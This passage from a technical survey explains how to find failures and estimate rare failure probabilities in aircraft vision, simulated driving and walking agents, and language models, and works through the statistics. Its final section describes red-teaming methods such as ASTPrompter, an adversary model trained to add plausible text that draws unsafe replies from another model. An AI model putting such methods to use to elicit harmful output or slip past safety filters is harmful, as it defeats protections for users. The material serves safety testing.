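Two methods estimate failure probabilities with more flexible forms of importance sampling that do not necessarily react to the state. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) describes each group of failures by a few main directions of variation. For the F-16's 1,200 disturbances, a full covariance matrix has about 720,000 separate entries, while ten directions take 12,000 numbers. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) transforms the disturbances with a reversible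 neural network and runs the cross-entropy method or a related algorithm in the transformed space.

Some newer diffusion methods both sample rare events and estimate their probability. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and Williams, 2026) guides a weighted population of samples towards a rare event and uses the weights to calculate its probability. On a climate model, it reports accurate estimates for events with probabilities from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$, at 9 to 1,413 times the speed of crude Monte Carlo. The diffusion model replaces the physical simulator, so the accuracy of the probability depends on how well the model represents rare weather.

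*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) also depends on a learned model. It multiplies the model's density by $e^{\beta S}$, where $S$ is a score for how dangerous a run is, and proves that this makes failures more common exactly when they score higher than safe runs. The method is for falsification, but the proof treats it as importance sampling, so a tester could in principle reweight the failures to estimate their probability. That estimate would be the probability under the learned model, which may differ from real operating conditions.

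*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies reactive proposals to language models. The proposal is an altered copy of the model, so the probability of each new word depends on the text so far. The method estimates probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$.

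## A runway detector: one set of simulations for search and estimation

SPAIS used 50,000 simulations for each estimate, which is too many when a single simulation is slow or expensive. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) used 999 simulated images to find failures of a runway detector, identify the most likely one and estimate how often the detector fails.

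### The detector and its test

The detector is a neural network that takes a picture from a forward-facing camera and predicts the runway's corners and a box around the runway. An autonomous cargo aircraft would use this output to work out its position during landing. In 2023, the group was using the method to support the aircraft's certification by the FAA.

The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane, and each test has two disturbances:

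- The *glide slope angle*, or steepness of the approach, lies between 1 and 7 degrees. It follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5.
- The distance to the runway lies between 0.1 and 4 nautical miles. It follows the right half of a normal distribution centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 nautical mile, because the aircraft needs the detection more as it gets closer.

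A test fails if the network misses the runway. There is no score for how close it came to missing, so the cross-entropy method would have nothing to base its temporary thresholds on.

This definition of failure does not cover cases where the detector reports the corners in the wrong place with high confidence. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, guard against such errors by checking in flight whether the predicted corners fit the runway's known shape.

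### Three ways to choose the next simulation

Bayesian Safety Validation (BSV) fits a surrogate to the results so far, uses it to choose three new inputs, simulates them and repeats. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, as in Part-X. BSV turns passes and failures into negative and positive numbers, fits the Gaussian process to them and converts the result into a predicted chance of failure, $\hat y(\mathbf{x})$, between 0 and 1. The Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty, $\hat\sigma(\mathbf{x})$. Before the first simulation, $\hat y$ is 0.5 everywhere.

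An *acquisition function* is a rule for choosing the next input from these predictions. BSV has three of them.

*Exploration* looks for new failure regions where the surrogate is most uncertain, so it mainly serves falsification:

$$\mathbf{x} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; \hat\sigma(\mathbf{x})\, p(\mathbf{x})^{1/(ak)}.$$

Here $k$ is the round number and $a$ is a constant. The exponent makes the search start with likely inputs and spread to less likely ones later. If $a$ is 1, an input that is a millionth as likely as another gets a millionth of the other's weight in round 1, but 87% of it in round 100.

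*Boundary refinement* looks for the border between safe and failing inputs:

$$\mathbf{x} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; \big[\hat y(\mathbf{x})\,(1-\hat y(\mathbf{x})) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma(\mathbf{x})\big]\, p(\mathbf{x})^{1/(ak)}.$$

The product $\hat y(1-\hat y)$ is largest where $\hat y$ is 0.5, at the border between predicted failure and non-failure. This rule helps estimate the failure probability, because the border determines how much of the disturbance model's probability counts as failure.

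*Failure sampling* draws a random input from those that the surrogate expects to fail, in proportion to their density:

$$\mathbf{x} \sim \mathbf{1}\{\hat y(\mathbf{x}) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma(\mathbf{x}) \ge 0.5\}\; p(\mathbf{x}).$$

This is the failure distribution with the surrogate's prediction in place of the simulator's result. It helps find the most likely failure and improves the surrogate where failures contribute most to the probability.

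### Three answers from the same runs

After the last round, BSV returns every simulated input that failed, which completes the falsification task. It reports the one with the highest density as the most likely failure. Both results come from real simulations, so an error in the surrogate cannot turn a safe input into a reported failure.

The probability is different. BSV places a grid of 500 by 500 points over the input box and asks the surrogate, not the simulator, whether each point fails:

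$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(\mathbf{x}_i) \ge 0.5\}}{\sum_i p(\mathbf{x}_i)}.$$

Moss and colleagues describe this as an unbiased estimate by importance sampling. With a fixed grid, there are no random draws, and the estimate is a weighted sum that approximates the surrogate's failure probability. Even if the 250,000 points were random draws, the estimate would be unbiased only for the surrogate's failure probability. A finer grid would reduce the error of the sum but not that of the surrogate.

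The formula also leaves out $\hat\sigma$. In an area without simulations, $\hat y$ may be 0.49 with a large uncertainty, and the sum then counts the whole area as safe.

For systems whose outcome is random even with a fixed input, BSV weights the real outcomes instead. The group tested this on a simulated agent that has to work out its own position. In the version with rare failures, about 9% of BSV's runs failed, compared with 0.041% under the disturbance model. The 0.041% reference probability came from 100,000 ordinary runs with about 41 failures, so it has a relative error of around 16%.

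### Toy problems with known answers

The group first tried BSV on three two-dimensional problems where it could calculate the true failure probability. One has a single failure region similar in shape to the detector's, one has two separate squares, and one has three separate rounded regions.

Crude Monte Carlo and population Monte Carlo, an adaptive form of importance sampling, each had 252,500 runs per repetition. BSV reached a smaller error with fewer than 1,000 runs. On the single-region problem, crude Monte Carlo found no failures, as expected, because the published formula implies that fewer than one run in 20 million fails.

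A comparison with other ways of choosing 999 inputs is more informative, because every method used the same surrogate and grid. Each table cell gives the relative error of the estimated probability.

| How the inputs were chosen | One region | Two squares | Three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Latin hypercube (evenly spread random points) | 45% | 24% | 10% |
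| Sobol sequence (evenly spread fixed points) | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Regular grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| BSV's three rules | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

On the single-region problem, the surrogate from Latin hypercube sampling classified 99.2% of the input box correctly, but its estimate of the failure probability was 45% off. The estimate is very sensitive to small mistakes at the most likely part of the failure border, and most of the box is so improbable that mistakes there hardly change it. BSV runs its simulations near that part of the border. On the three-region problem, where failures are more common, a regular grid did almost as well as BSV.

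The group also tested the rules separately on the two squares, one of which is less likely than the other, with 90 simulations in each of five repetitions:

| Rule | Share of runs that failed | Density of the most likely failure found | Error in the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 0.00029 | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 0.00025 | 94% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 0.00186 | 22% |
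| All three | 30% | 0.00243 | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement alone found many failures but got the probability almost completely wrong. It probably found the less likely square and kept tracing its edges, since its most likely failure had only a tenth of the density of the full method's. Exploration alone found few failures, all unlikely, but covered the box well enough to give a good estimate. The full method's lead over exploration in the last column is small given only five repetitions, but it found failures that were much more likely.

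Two later methods also balance such aims. *ProEval* (2026) uses one Gaussian process to evaluate generative AI, with separate rules for estimating average performance and finding failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) favors both likely failures and varied conditions. It reduces the number of resource-intensive tests by using a stand-in system that is easier to run. The method aims to find many different failures, not to estimate their probability.

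### The runway results

BSV ran 999 simulations on the runway detector over 333 rounds. The network missed the runway in 571 of them, and these failures fell in several separate regions. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, so crude Monte Carlo would have found about six failures in the same number of runs.

The most likely failure BSV found had a density of 0.02. This isn't a 2% chance, but it gives a rough check on the estimated failure probability of 0.58%. The disturbance model's highest density is about 0.64, for a 3-degree approach close to the runway. With two normal disturbances, the share of tests with a density of 0.02 or less is 0.02/0.64, or about 3%. If no failure is more likely than the one BSV found, all failures fall within that share, so the true probability cannot be much above 3%, which is consistent with the estimate.

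This check is weak, and the study includes no stronger one. Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, and the group did not estimate it with any other method. The estimate settled after a little over 400 simulations, but it would also have settled if the surrogate had missed a region and no more simulations had been run there. Crude Monte Carlo could have given an independent estimate with a relative error of 10% in about 17,000 runs.

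The failure probability is also per image, not per landing. Under the disturbance model, a detector that fails on every approach steeper than 4.25 degrees and one that fails whenever the runway is between 2.6 and 2.9 nautical miles away would both have a failure probability of about 0.6%. The first would fail on about 0.6% of landings, but the second would fail at some point during every approach that starts more than 2.9 nautical miles out. Whether the second fault is dangerous depends on how well the aircraft tolerates a short gap in detection.

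Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the disturbance model, which flight data could improve. If the model changes, the tester can put the new densities into the grid formula, but the surrogate may be inaccurate where the old model assigned little probability. They leave weather, time of day, roll angle and other runways for later work.

### What a missed region does to each answer

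Suppose a detector fails on approaches steeper than 4.25 degrees or shallower than 1.65 degrees. Under the runway study's disturbance model, the steep region has a probability of 0.62% and the shallow one 0.34%. The table shows the failure probability BSV would estimate if its simulations missed one region and its surrogate was perfect everywhere else.

| | Both regions found | Shallow region missed | Steep region missed |
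|---|---|---|---|
| Does a failure exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most likely failure | 4.25°, density 0.028 | 4.25°, density 0.028 | 1.65°, density 0.017 |
| Failure probability | 0.96% | 0.62% | 0.34% |

Falsification succeeds in every case and may find hundreds of failing images. The reported most likely failure is wrong only if the search misses the region that contains it. The estimated probability is too low if the search misses either region, by 36% or 64% here, depending on which one it misses. As with importance sampling around a single failure, the tester can't tell from the results that a region was missed.

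The surrogate can also find a region but misplace its border. If it puts the steep border at 4.20 degrees instead of 4.25, the estimated probability of that region rises from 0.62% to 0.82%. At 4.30 degrees, it falls to 0.47%. An error of 0.05 degrees changes the estimate by a quarter to a third, but it doesn't change the failures that BSV has already simulated.

### Bringing real runs into the estimate

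Booth and Renganathan (2024), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, make the same criticism of any estimate that relies only on a surrogate's predictions. They use part of the simulation budget to locate the border, then draw a large sample from the disturbance model and run the remaining simulations on the draws whose classification is least certain. The final estimate uses simulation results for those draws and the surrogate's predictions for the rest. This corrects many mistakes near a known border but helps less with a missed region that the surrogate classifies as safe with high confidence.

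In a later paper, the same two researchers add an explicit correction. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, split the failure probability into two parts. Write $F(\mathbf{x})$ for the simulator's result and $\hat F(\mathbf{x})$ for the surrogate's prediction, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\hat F(\mathbf{x})\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\big(F(\mathbf{x}) - \hat F(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\right].$$

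The surrogate can calculate the left part cheaply from a very large sample. The right part uses real simulations to correct its mistakes.

The identity is exact, but the method estimates the correction from the same runs that trained the surrogate. Under the paper's formula, the Gaussian process passes exactly through every training result, so $F$ and $\hat F$ agree on all of those runs and the estimated correction is zero, however wrong the surrogate is elsewhere. The claim that the estimate is unbiased therefore doesn't hold in this form. Estimating the correction from new runs would fix the problem but would require more simulations.

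The method still did well in tests with two to five inputs. For a rotating shaft with a failure probability of 4.7 in a million, its estimate was close to the true value with fewer than 100 simulations. The surrogate was probably accurate enough to need little correction. The method also draws some inputs from the disturbance model in every round, which guarantees that it eventually finds every failure region, but not that it does so within a fixed budget.

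In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use the surrogate only to choose where to simulate. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the runs from the region where the surrogate predicts failures and the rest from the disturbance model, then weight the simulation results. As in the earlier mixtures, drawing from both caps the weights, here at $1/(1-\alpha)$. This cap lets them prove an upper limit on the failure probability that holds at a chosen confidence level even if the surrogate is wrong.

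They tested this on a simulated quadrotor drone that has to stay within a range of heights. The surrogate's region left out some failures, but the limit was still 1.38%, close to the reference value of 1.37%. A standard limit from crude Monte Carlo was 1.43%. The certification company DNV's account of this work, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, adds that such a limit depends on a realistic simulator and disturbance model.

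The quadrotor result took a million simulations. With $N$ runs and a confidence level of $1-\beta$, the limit is the estimate plus a term for its measured variance and a further term,

$$\frac{7\,\ln(2/\beta)}{3\,(N-1)\,(1-\alpha)}.$$

With 999 runs, 95% confidence and half the draws from the surrogate's region, this last term alone is 1.7%, three times the failure probability BSV reported for the runway detector. Crude Monte Carlo with six failures in 999 runs would give an upper limit of about 1.2%.

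## Simulated driving and walking agents: one failure predictor, two uses

BSV's surrogate was trained on the runway detector's own failures, but a well-trained agent may fail so rarely that thousands of runs produce no failures to train a surrogate on. Failures are easier to collect during the agent's training, because an agent that learns by trial and error fails often before it becomes good. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used failures from weaker versions of an agent to predict where the final version would fail. They used the same predictor to search for failures and to estimate how often they occur. This was an early result on agents that are modest by today's standards, and several later testing tools build on its search method.

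### The tasks and the predictor

In the driving task, an agent steers a simulated car around a track, and it fails if the car hits a wall. In the humanoid task, the agent controls a simulated human-like body and fails if the body falls. The tester chooses only the *start* $x$ of each run, which is the shape of the track or the initial pose of the body. The disturbance model $p(x)$ says how likely each start is. The rest of the run may involve chance, so the same start can end in a failure once and a success the next time. If $f(x)$ is the chance of failure from start $x$, the overall failure probability is

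$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x).$$

The usual way to evaluate such agents is crude Monte Carlo. Uesato and colleagues found that it could miss failures entirely, sometimes even when testing used as much computation as training.

The predictor is trained on runs of weaker agents, many of which the developers already have from training. Each record contains a start, the outcome and a description of the agent, such as how far its training had progressed. This description helps the predictor distinguish failures caused by a difficult start from those caused by an agent that was still failing almost everywhere. The tester then computes the predicted risk $\hat f(x)$ for the final agent.

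To search for failures, the tester draws many starts, ranks them by $\hat f(x)$ and runs the agent on the riskiest. To estimate the failure probability, the tester draws starts from a proposal distribution $q(x)$ that makes risky ones more likely and weights each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$, as in importance sampling. Uesato's group reports that these methods found failures and estimated failure rates in minutes to hours, compared with days for standard evaluation.

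### Why the best proposal uses a square root

When the outcome of a run is partly random, the best proposal does not draw starts in proportion to $p(x)f(x)$, which is how often each start appears among failures.

A run from start $x$ contributes $p(x)/q(x)$ to the estimate if it fails, which happens with probability $f(x)$, and zero otherwise. The second moment of a single run is therefore

$$\sum_x q(x)\,f(x)\,\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)^2} = \sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}.$$

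The mean is $P_{\text{fail}}$ for every valid proposal, so the proposal with the smallest second moment also has the smallest variance. Since $q$ sums to one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\left(\sum_x p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\right)^2 \le \left(\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}\right)\left(\sum_x q(x)\right) = \sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The two sides are equal exactly when

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

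The failure distribution was the ideal proposal in earlier sections because $\mathbf{x}$ contained every random disturbance in the run. Each $\mathbf{x}$ therefore determined whether the run failed, so $f$ was 0 or 1 and equal to its own square root. Here the tester controls only the start, and randomness during the run adds variance that no choice of start can remove.

Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, had already proved a more general version of this result. Their example was a wind turbine simulator that takes about a minute to simulate ten minutes of operation, while engineers want to know the chance of failure over 50 years. They had no weaker turbines to learn from, so they used some of their runs to estimate $f$ and the rest to sample from the resulting proposal. If the model of $f$ has the right form and $n$ is the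 total number of runs, the number used to estimate $f$ should grow in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, so a thousand times as many runs in total would include only a hundred times as many for estimating $f$.

A tester can draw a start from $p$, keep it with probability $\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$ and otherwise draw again, so only accepted starts need to be simulated. Computing the weights also requires the average of $\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$ over ordinary starts, which the tester can estimate with little compute by applying the predictor to a large sample of them.

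### Two scenarios

Suppose there are only two possible starts. Scenario A occurs 99% of the time and has a failure chance of 0.0001. Scenario B occurs 1% of the time and has a failure chance of 0.25. The failure probability is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = 0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.25 = 0.002599.$$

A search with a perfect predictor tests only B and finds a failure after four runs on average. For the best estimator, A's share of the runs is

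$$q(A) = \frac{0.99 \times \sqrt{0.0001}}{0.99 \times \sqrt{0.0001} + 0.01 \times \sqrt{0.25}} = \frac{0.0099}{0.0149} \approx 66\%.$$

B is 2,500 times as likely to fail as A, but the square root reduces this to a factor of 50. Since A is 99 times as common, it gets about twice as many runs as B.

The variance of a single run is $0.0149^2 - 0.002599^2$, or about 0.000215. For crude Monte Carlo it is $0.002599 \times (1 - 0.002599)$, or about 0.00259, which is twelve times as much.

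| How the tester chooses starts | Runs in A | Runs in B | Average runs to first failure | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From $p$ (crude Monte Carlo) | 99% | 1% | 385 | 38,400 |
| In proportion to $p f$ | 3.8% | 96.2% | 4.2 | 38,400 |
| In proportion to $p\sqrt{f}$ | 66% | 34% | 12 | 3,200 |
| Only B (search) | 0% | 100% | 4 | biased |

Drawing in proportion to $pf$ finds failures almost as well as a pure search, but has exactly the same variance as crude Monte Carlo. The variance is high because of A, where a failure happens only once in about 260,000 runs but has a weight of 26, compared with about 0.01 for a failure in B.

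In this example, though, a tester with a small budget would do rather well by ignoring A, because B accounts for 96% of the failure probability. A thousand runs in B alone, weighted by 0.01, would give an estimate about 4% too low on average, with a random error of about 5%. The square-root proposal has an error of 18% after the same number of runs.

But it's only safe to ignore A if the tester already knows that A almost never fails. If A's failure chance were 0.01 instead of 0.0001, A would cause 80% of all failures, and the estimate from B alone would be a fifth of the true value. Nothing in those thousand runs would reveal the mistake. The square-root proposal, even if calculated with 0.0001 for A, would put about 660 of the runs in A, and six or seven of them would fail.

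### Search results on later agents

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) tested the 2018 search method on three new agents, one that parks a car, one that walks as a humanoid robot and one that drives along a winding road. The paper's own tool, INDAGO, also trains a predictor on the agent's training log. It can take a start from a recorded failure and change it step by step to raise the predicted risk, instead of ranking random starts. The table shows the average number of failures in 100 tests.

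| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest predicted risk among random starts (2018 method) | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing from recorded failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic search from recorded failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

On the humanoid, the 2018 method's lead over random starts was statistically significant but too small to show in the rounded averages. The humanoid predictor still had the highest precision of the three: when it predicted a failure in held-out training records, it was right 62% of the time. But those records came from nearly all of training, so the precision partly measured how well it predicted the failures of weak agents.

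The genetic search found the most failures, but most of its 42 driving failures involved similar behaviour. Hill climbing found fewer failures, spread much more evenly across different kinds of behaviour. With further training, all three agents learned to handle the starting conditions that had made them fail, so the tests hadn't been impossible.

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) builds on INDAGO and makes variety among the tests an explicit second goal of the search. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses knowledge of the task to guide testing instead. By default, its method starts with tests at the edges of the range of possible starting conditions, and it was among the fastest of five methods at finding a first failure.

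*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the predictor with a *world model*, a neural network that learns how the agent and its surroundings change from one moment to the next. For each candidate start, it generates several runs with this model and averages their predicted risk of failure. The world model needs step-by-step records, which the training log already contains. Earlier predictors used only the start and the outcome.

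Xu's group gave every method 50 real simulations on similar parking, humanoid and driving tasks, and counted only failures from starts not already logged as failures. Ranking random starts with ten world models averaged together found 6.6 new failures in parking, 21.5 in the humanoid task and 12.2 in driving. Ranking them with ten INDAGO-style classifiers instead found 2.7, 14.3 and 6.4. Random testing found 0.5 in parking.

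Excluding known failures made a large difference. In one driving experiment, a genetic search guided by the world models produced an average of 36.8 failures, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the log.

### Do weak and strong agents fail in the same places?

All the methods that learn from a training log assume that weak and strong agents have at least some failures in common. Xu and colleagues provide a direct test, because they ran the final agents again on thousands of starts from the logs. Their counts imply roughly the following:

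| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures that still fail | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Recorded successes that now fail | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |
| Share of the final agent's failures that the log records as successes | 30% | 57% | 44% |

In the humanoid and driving tasks, the final agent was about ten times as likely to fail on a start where a weaker agent had failed as on other starts. In parking, it was almost 90 times as likely. This strongly supports using such starts to search for failures. Using them alone to estimate the failure probability is risky, because the last row shows that a tester who ran only recorded failures would miss between about a third and more than half of the starts on which the final agent failed.

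The humanoid and driving simulators can give different results from the same start, so a few labels would have changed even if the agent hadn't.

How much the failures overlap also depends on the agent. When Biagiola and Tonella replayed recorded failures on their original parking agent, it failed 31 times on average, more often than in either INDAGO search in the table. They then trained new agents on easier versions of the tasks to make them more robust to their earlier failures. Replaying recorded failures on these agents produced only 1 failure in parking, 1 in the humanoid task and 2 in driving, while random starts produced 1, 1 and 0.

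The same researchers trained a predictor on how close each run came to failure, for example how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. Using it, they found 3, 12 and 10 failures in 100 tests of the new agents. Most of the old failures had disappeared, but the starts that had once caused difficulty still helped predict new failures.

### What happens when the assumption is false

A strong agent can also fail in ways that no weaker version did. For instance, a car that drives very slowly early in training never enters a bend fast enough to skid. A predictor trained on its crashes could rate a sharp bend as safe for the much faster final agent.

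If this happens, a search wastes its runs on starts that the final agent can handle. Any failure it finds is still real, but finding none shows only that the agent passed tests chosen for earlier versions of the agent.

An estimate, by contrast, can be badly wrong. Suppose one start in a hundred belongs to a third scenario, C, which the tester had counted as part of A. The final agent fails in C half the time, but the predicted risk there is one in a hundred million. The true failure probability is then about 0.0076. The square-root proposal samples C only once in about 15,000 runs, so about four in five batches of 3,200 runs contain no run from C. These batches give an estimate of around 0.0026, a third of the true value, with an apparent error of about 10%. If a batch includes one failure in C, that run has a weight of 148 and raises the estimate to about 0.05, more than six times the true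 value.

Smaller errors in the predictor also affect the two uses differently. A search depends only on the order of the scores. Xu and colleagues use only the order because they trained the world model on extra failures, so its scores may not be true probabilities. A proposal also depends on the ratios between scores. Halving every score doesn't change the proposal, but if the predictor ranks all starts correctly and exaggerates the differences between them, the proposal will give too few runs to the starts predicted to be safe.

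The tester can limit the error by drawing a tenth of the starts from $p$, as with a proposal centred on a known failure. In the example, about three of the 3,200 runs then fall in C, and about four batches in five contain at least one failure there. No failure can have a weight above 10, so a single run in C no longer dominates the estimate.

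## Language models: finding a bad output and measuring how often it occurs

Language models searched for faults in another system in the transmission benchmark, but they can also be the system under test. The prompt is then the main disturbance, and a failure is a reply that a judge, often another language model, labels as harmful or otherwise unwanted. Models normally generate each *token* (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a bad reply only some of the time.

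### Three failure rates for one model

As with the driving agents, the overall failure probability is an average: each prompt's chance of a bad reply, weighted by how often that prompt occurs. What this number means depends on where the prompts come from:

- **One prompt.** The tester samples many replies to a single prompt, and the rate is the share that are bad.
- **A constructed test set.** The tester averages over prompts that somebody wrote or generated for the test.
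- **Real use.** The average is over the prompts that users actually send.

Suppose a model gives a bad reply to one odd prompt 20% of the time and never fails otherwise. On a test set of 100 prompts that includes it, the failure rate is 0.2%. If one message in ten million is this prompt, the failure rate in real use is two in 100 million. A service that receives 2.5 billion messages a day would still give about 50 bad replies daily.

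Whether a test finds a harmful output also depends on how many replies it samples per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. With *greedy decoding*, where the model always picks the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. They then sampled 10,000 random replies per request, and 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

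The 74.0% resembles a find rate because it rises with the number of attempts. It would also be 74% if every request had only a 1 in 7,400 chance of a harmful reply on each attempt. Qwen2.5-7B also had 1.6% with greedy decoding but reached 63.9% after 10,000 samples. Neither percentage measures how often harmful replies occur in real use, because the benchmark contains only harmful requests.

### Searching for likely prompts

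*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts AST, which Lee's group had used on aircraft, to language models. Each test starts with a harmless conversation from Reddit. In each of three rounds, a second language model, the *adversary*, adds a passage, and the system under test, the *defender*, continues the text. The main defender was a version of Llama-3.1 8B without the later training that makes a model an assistant.

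For a conversation $s$, an added passage $a$ and a continuation $y$, the adversary's reward is

$$R = \alpha\,u(y) + \zeta\,u(a, y) + \gamma\,\frac{\log p_{\text{def}}(a \mid s)}{|a|}.$$

Here $u$ is an unsafety score between 0 and 1 from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. The second term covers text whose parts are harmless separately but unsafe when combined. The third is the average log probability per token that the defender assigns to the passage. The adversary writes two passages for the same conversation and is trained to favor the one with the higher reward.

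With $\gamma = 0$, this would be a search for any prompt that produces an unsafe reply, which is equivalent to falsification. Such searches often return strange text that few people would type and that a filter can catch. Likely passages are harder to filter and can come up in harmless conversations. Hardy and colleagues varied $\gamma$ and found the expected trade-off, in which an adversary optimized only for unsafe replies wrote less likely passages.

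"Likely" here means that the defender assigns the text a high probability, which isn't the same as a user being likely to write it. The table shows the results on Llama-3.1 8B. Log perplexity is the average negative log probability per token, so a lower number means more likely text.

| Source of the passages | Unsafe replies | Average log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
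| Copy of Llama trained on prompts known to elicit toxic text | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier search method | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| Prompts written by people | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Unmodified copy of Llama | 2.6% | 3.07 |

According to the paper's summary, ASTPrompter's success rate is 5.1 times higher and its inputs are 2.1 times more likely. The 2.1 figure matches the per-token likelihood gap between ASTPrompter and AdvPrompter. But the most successful baseline, with a 7.4% success rate, produced slightly more likely passages than ASTPrompter did.

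Small differences per token also add up. ASTPrompter's passages have a log perplexity 0.6 higher than the unmodified copy's, which makes a 20-token passage about 160,000 times less likely. ASTPrompter's reward divides by length, so it doesn't count the full drop in likelihood, whereas the original AST reward adds up the log probabilities. The passage with the highest ASTPrompter reward therefore may not be the most likely failure.

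The first and last rows of the table report different quantities. The 39.0% is a find rate, while the 2.6% is a crude Monte Carlo estimate of a failure probability, because an unmodified copy of the defender draws passages from exactly the distribution that defines "likely" here.

Hardy's group also trained adversaries from four models and tested each against all four models as defenders. Against Llama, the average unsafety score ranged from 0.07 to 0.70, depending on the adversary. The strongest adversary, trained from Mistral-7B, scored between 0.66 and 0.76 against every defender. Scores hardly changed with the defender, so they measure the adversary's strength much more than the defender's safety.

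### Estimating the probability of one rare token

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a much simpler failure so that they could check their estimates. The model reads a random input and "fails" if it predicts one particular token next. Decoding is greedy, so the input alone determines the outcome.

The experiments used eight *formal input distributions*, rules that give the exact probability of every possible input. One produces random Spanish tokens, another hexadecimal characters, and a third fragments of Python code that end in a colon. Each token in an input is independent of the others. The experiments tested three very small language models, with one, two and four layers.

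For each model and input distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to measure reference probabilities. They selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. A token with probability near $10^{-9}$ occurred only about four times, so its reference probability has a relative error near 50%. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model runs. With that many runs, crude Monte Carlo would usually return zero.

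Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first, ITGIS, makes a token more likely at position $i$ if it tends to raise the model's score for the target:

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T},$$

where $s_i(x_i)$ is the token's average effect, estimated from gradients, and $T$ controls the size of the change. This proposal still treats every position separately. The second method, MHIS, uses the whole input:

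$$q(\mathbf{x}) \propto p(\mathbf{x})\,e^{M_t(\mathbf{x})/T},$$

where $M_t(\mathbf{x})$ is the model's score for the target token. It draws inputs with a Markov chain and can favour combinations of tokens that have no effect individually.

The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't require finding a failing input. Before choosing a token, the model computes a list of numbers called its final *activation*. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the activations from ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD's estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The second, simpler method fits a bell curve to the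 gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Both importance samplers beat QLD, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same constant for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones.

This ranking depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, the loss is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

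An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To prevent infinite losses, each estimate $\hat p$ was replaced before scoring with $a\hat p^{\,c} + b$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ were chosen using the true probabilities of other tokens. A tester who needs an estimate does not have those true probabilities.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test without this correction. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for those tokens. The paper's own method, GA-AMLS, keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, varies them and repeats. It then estimates the probability by multiplying the shares that survived each round.

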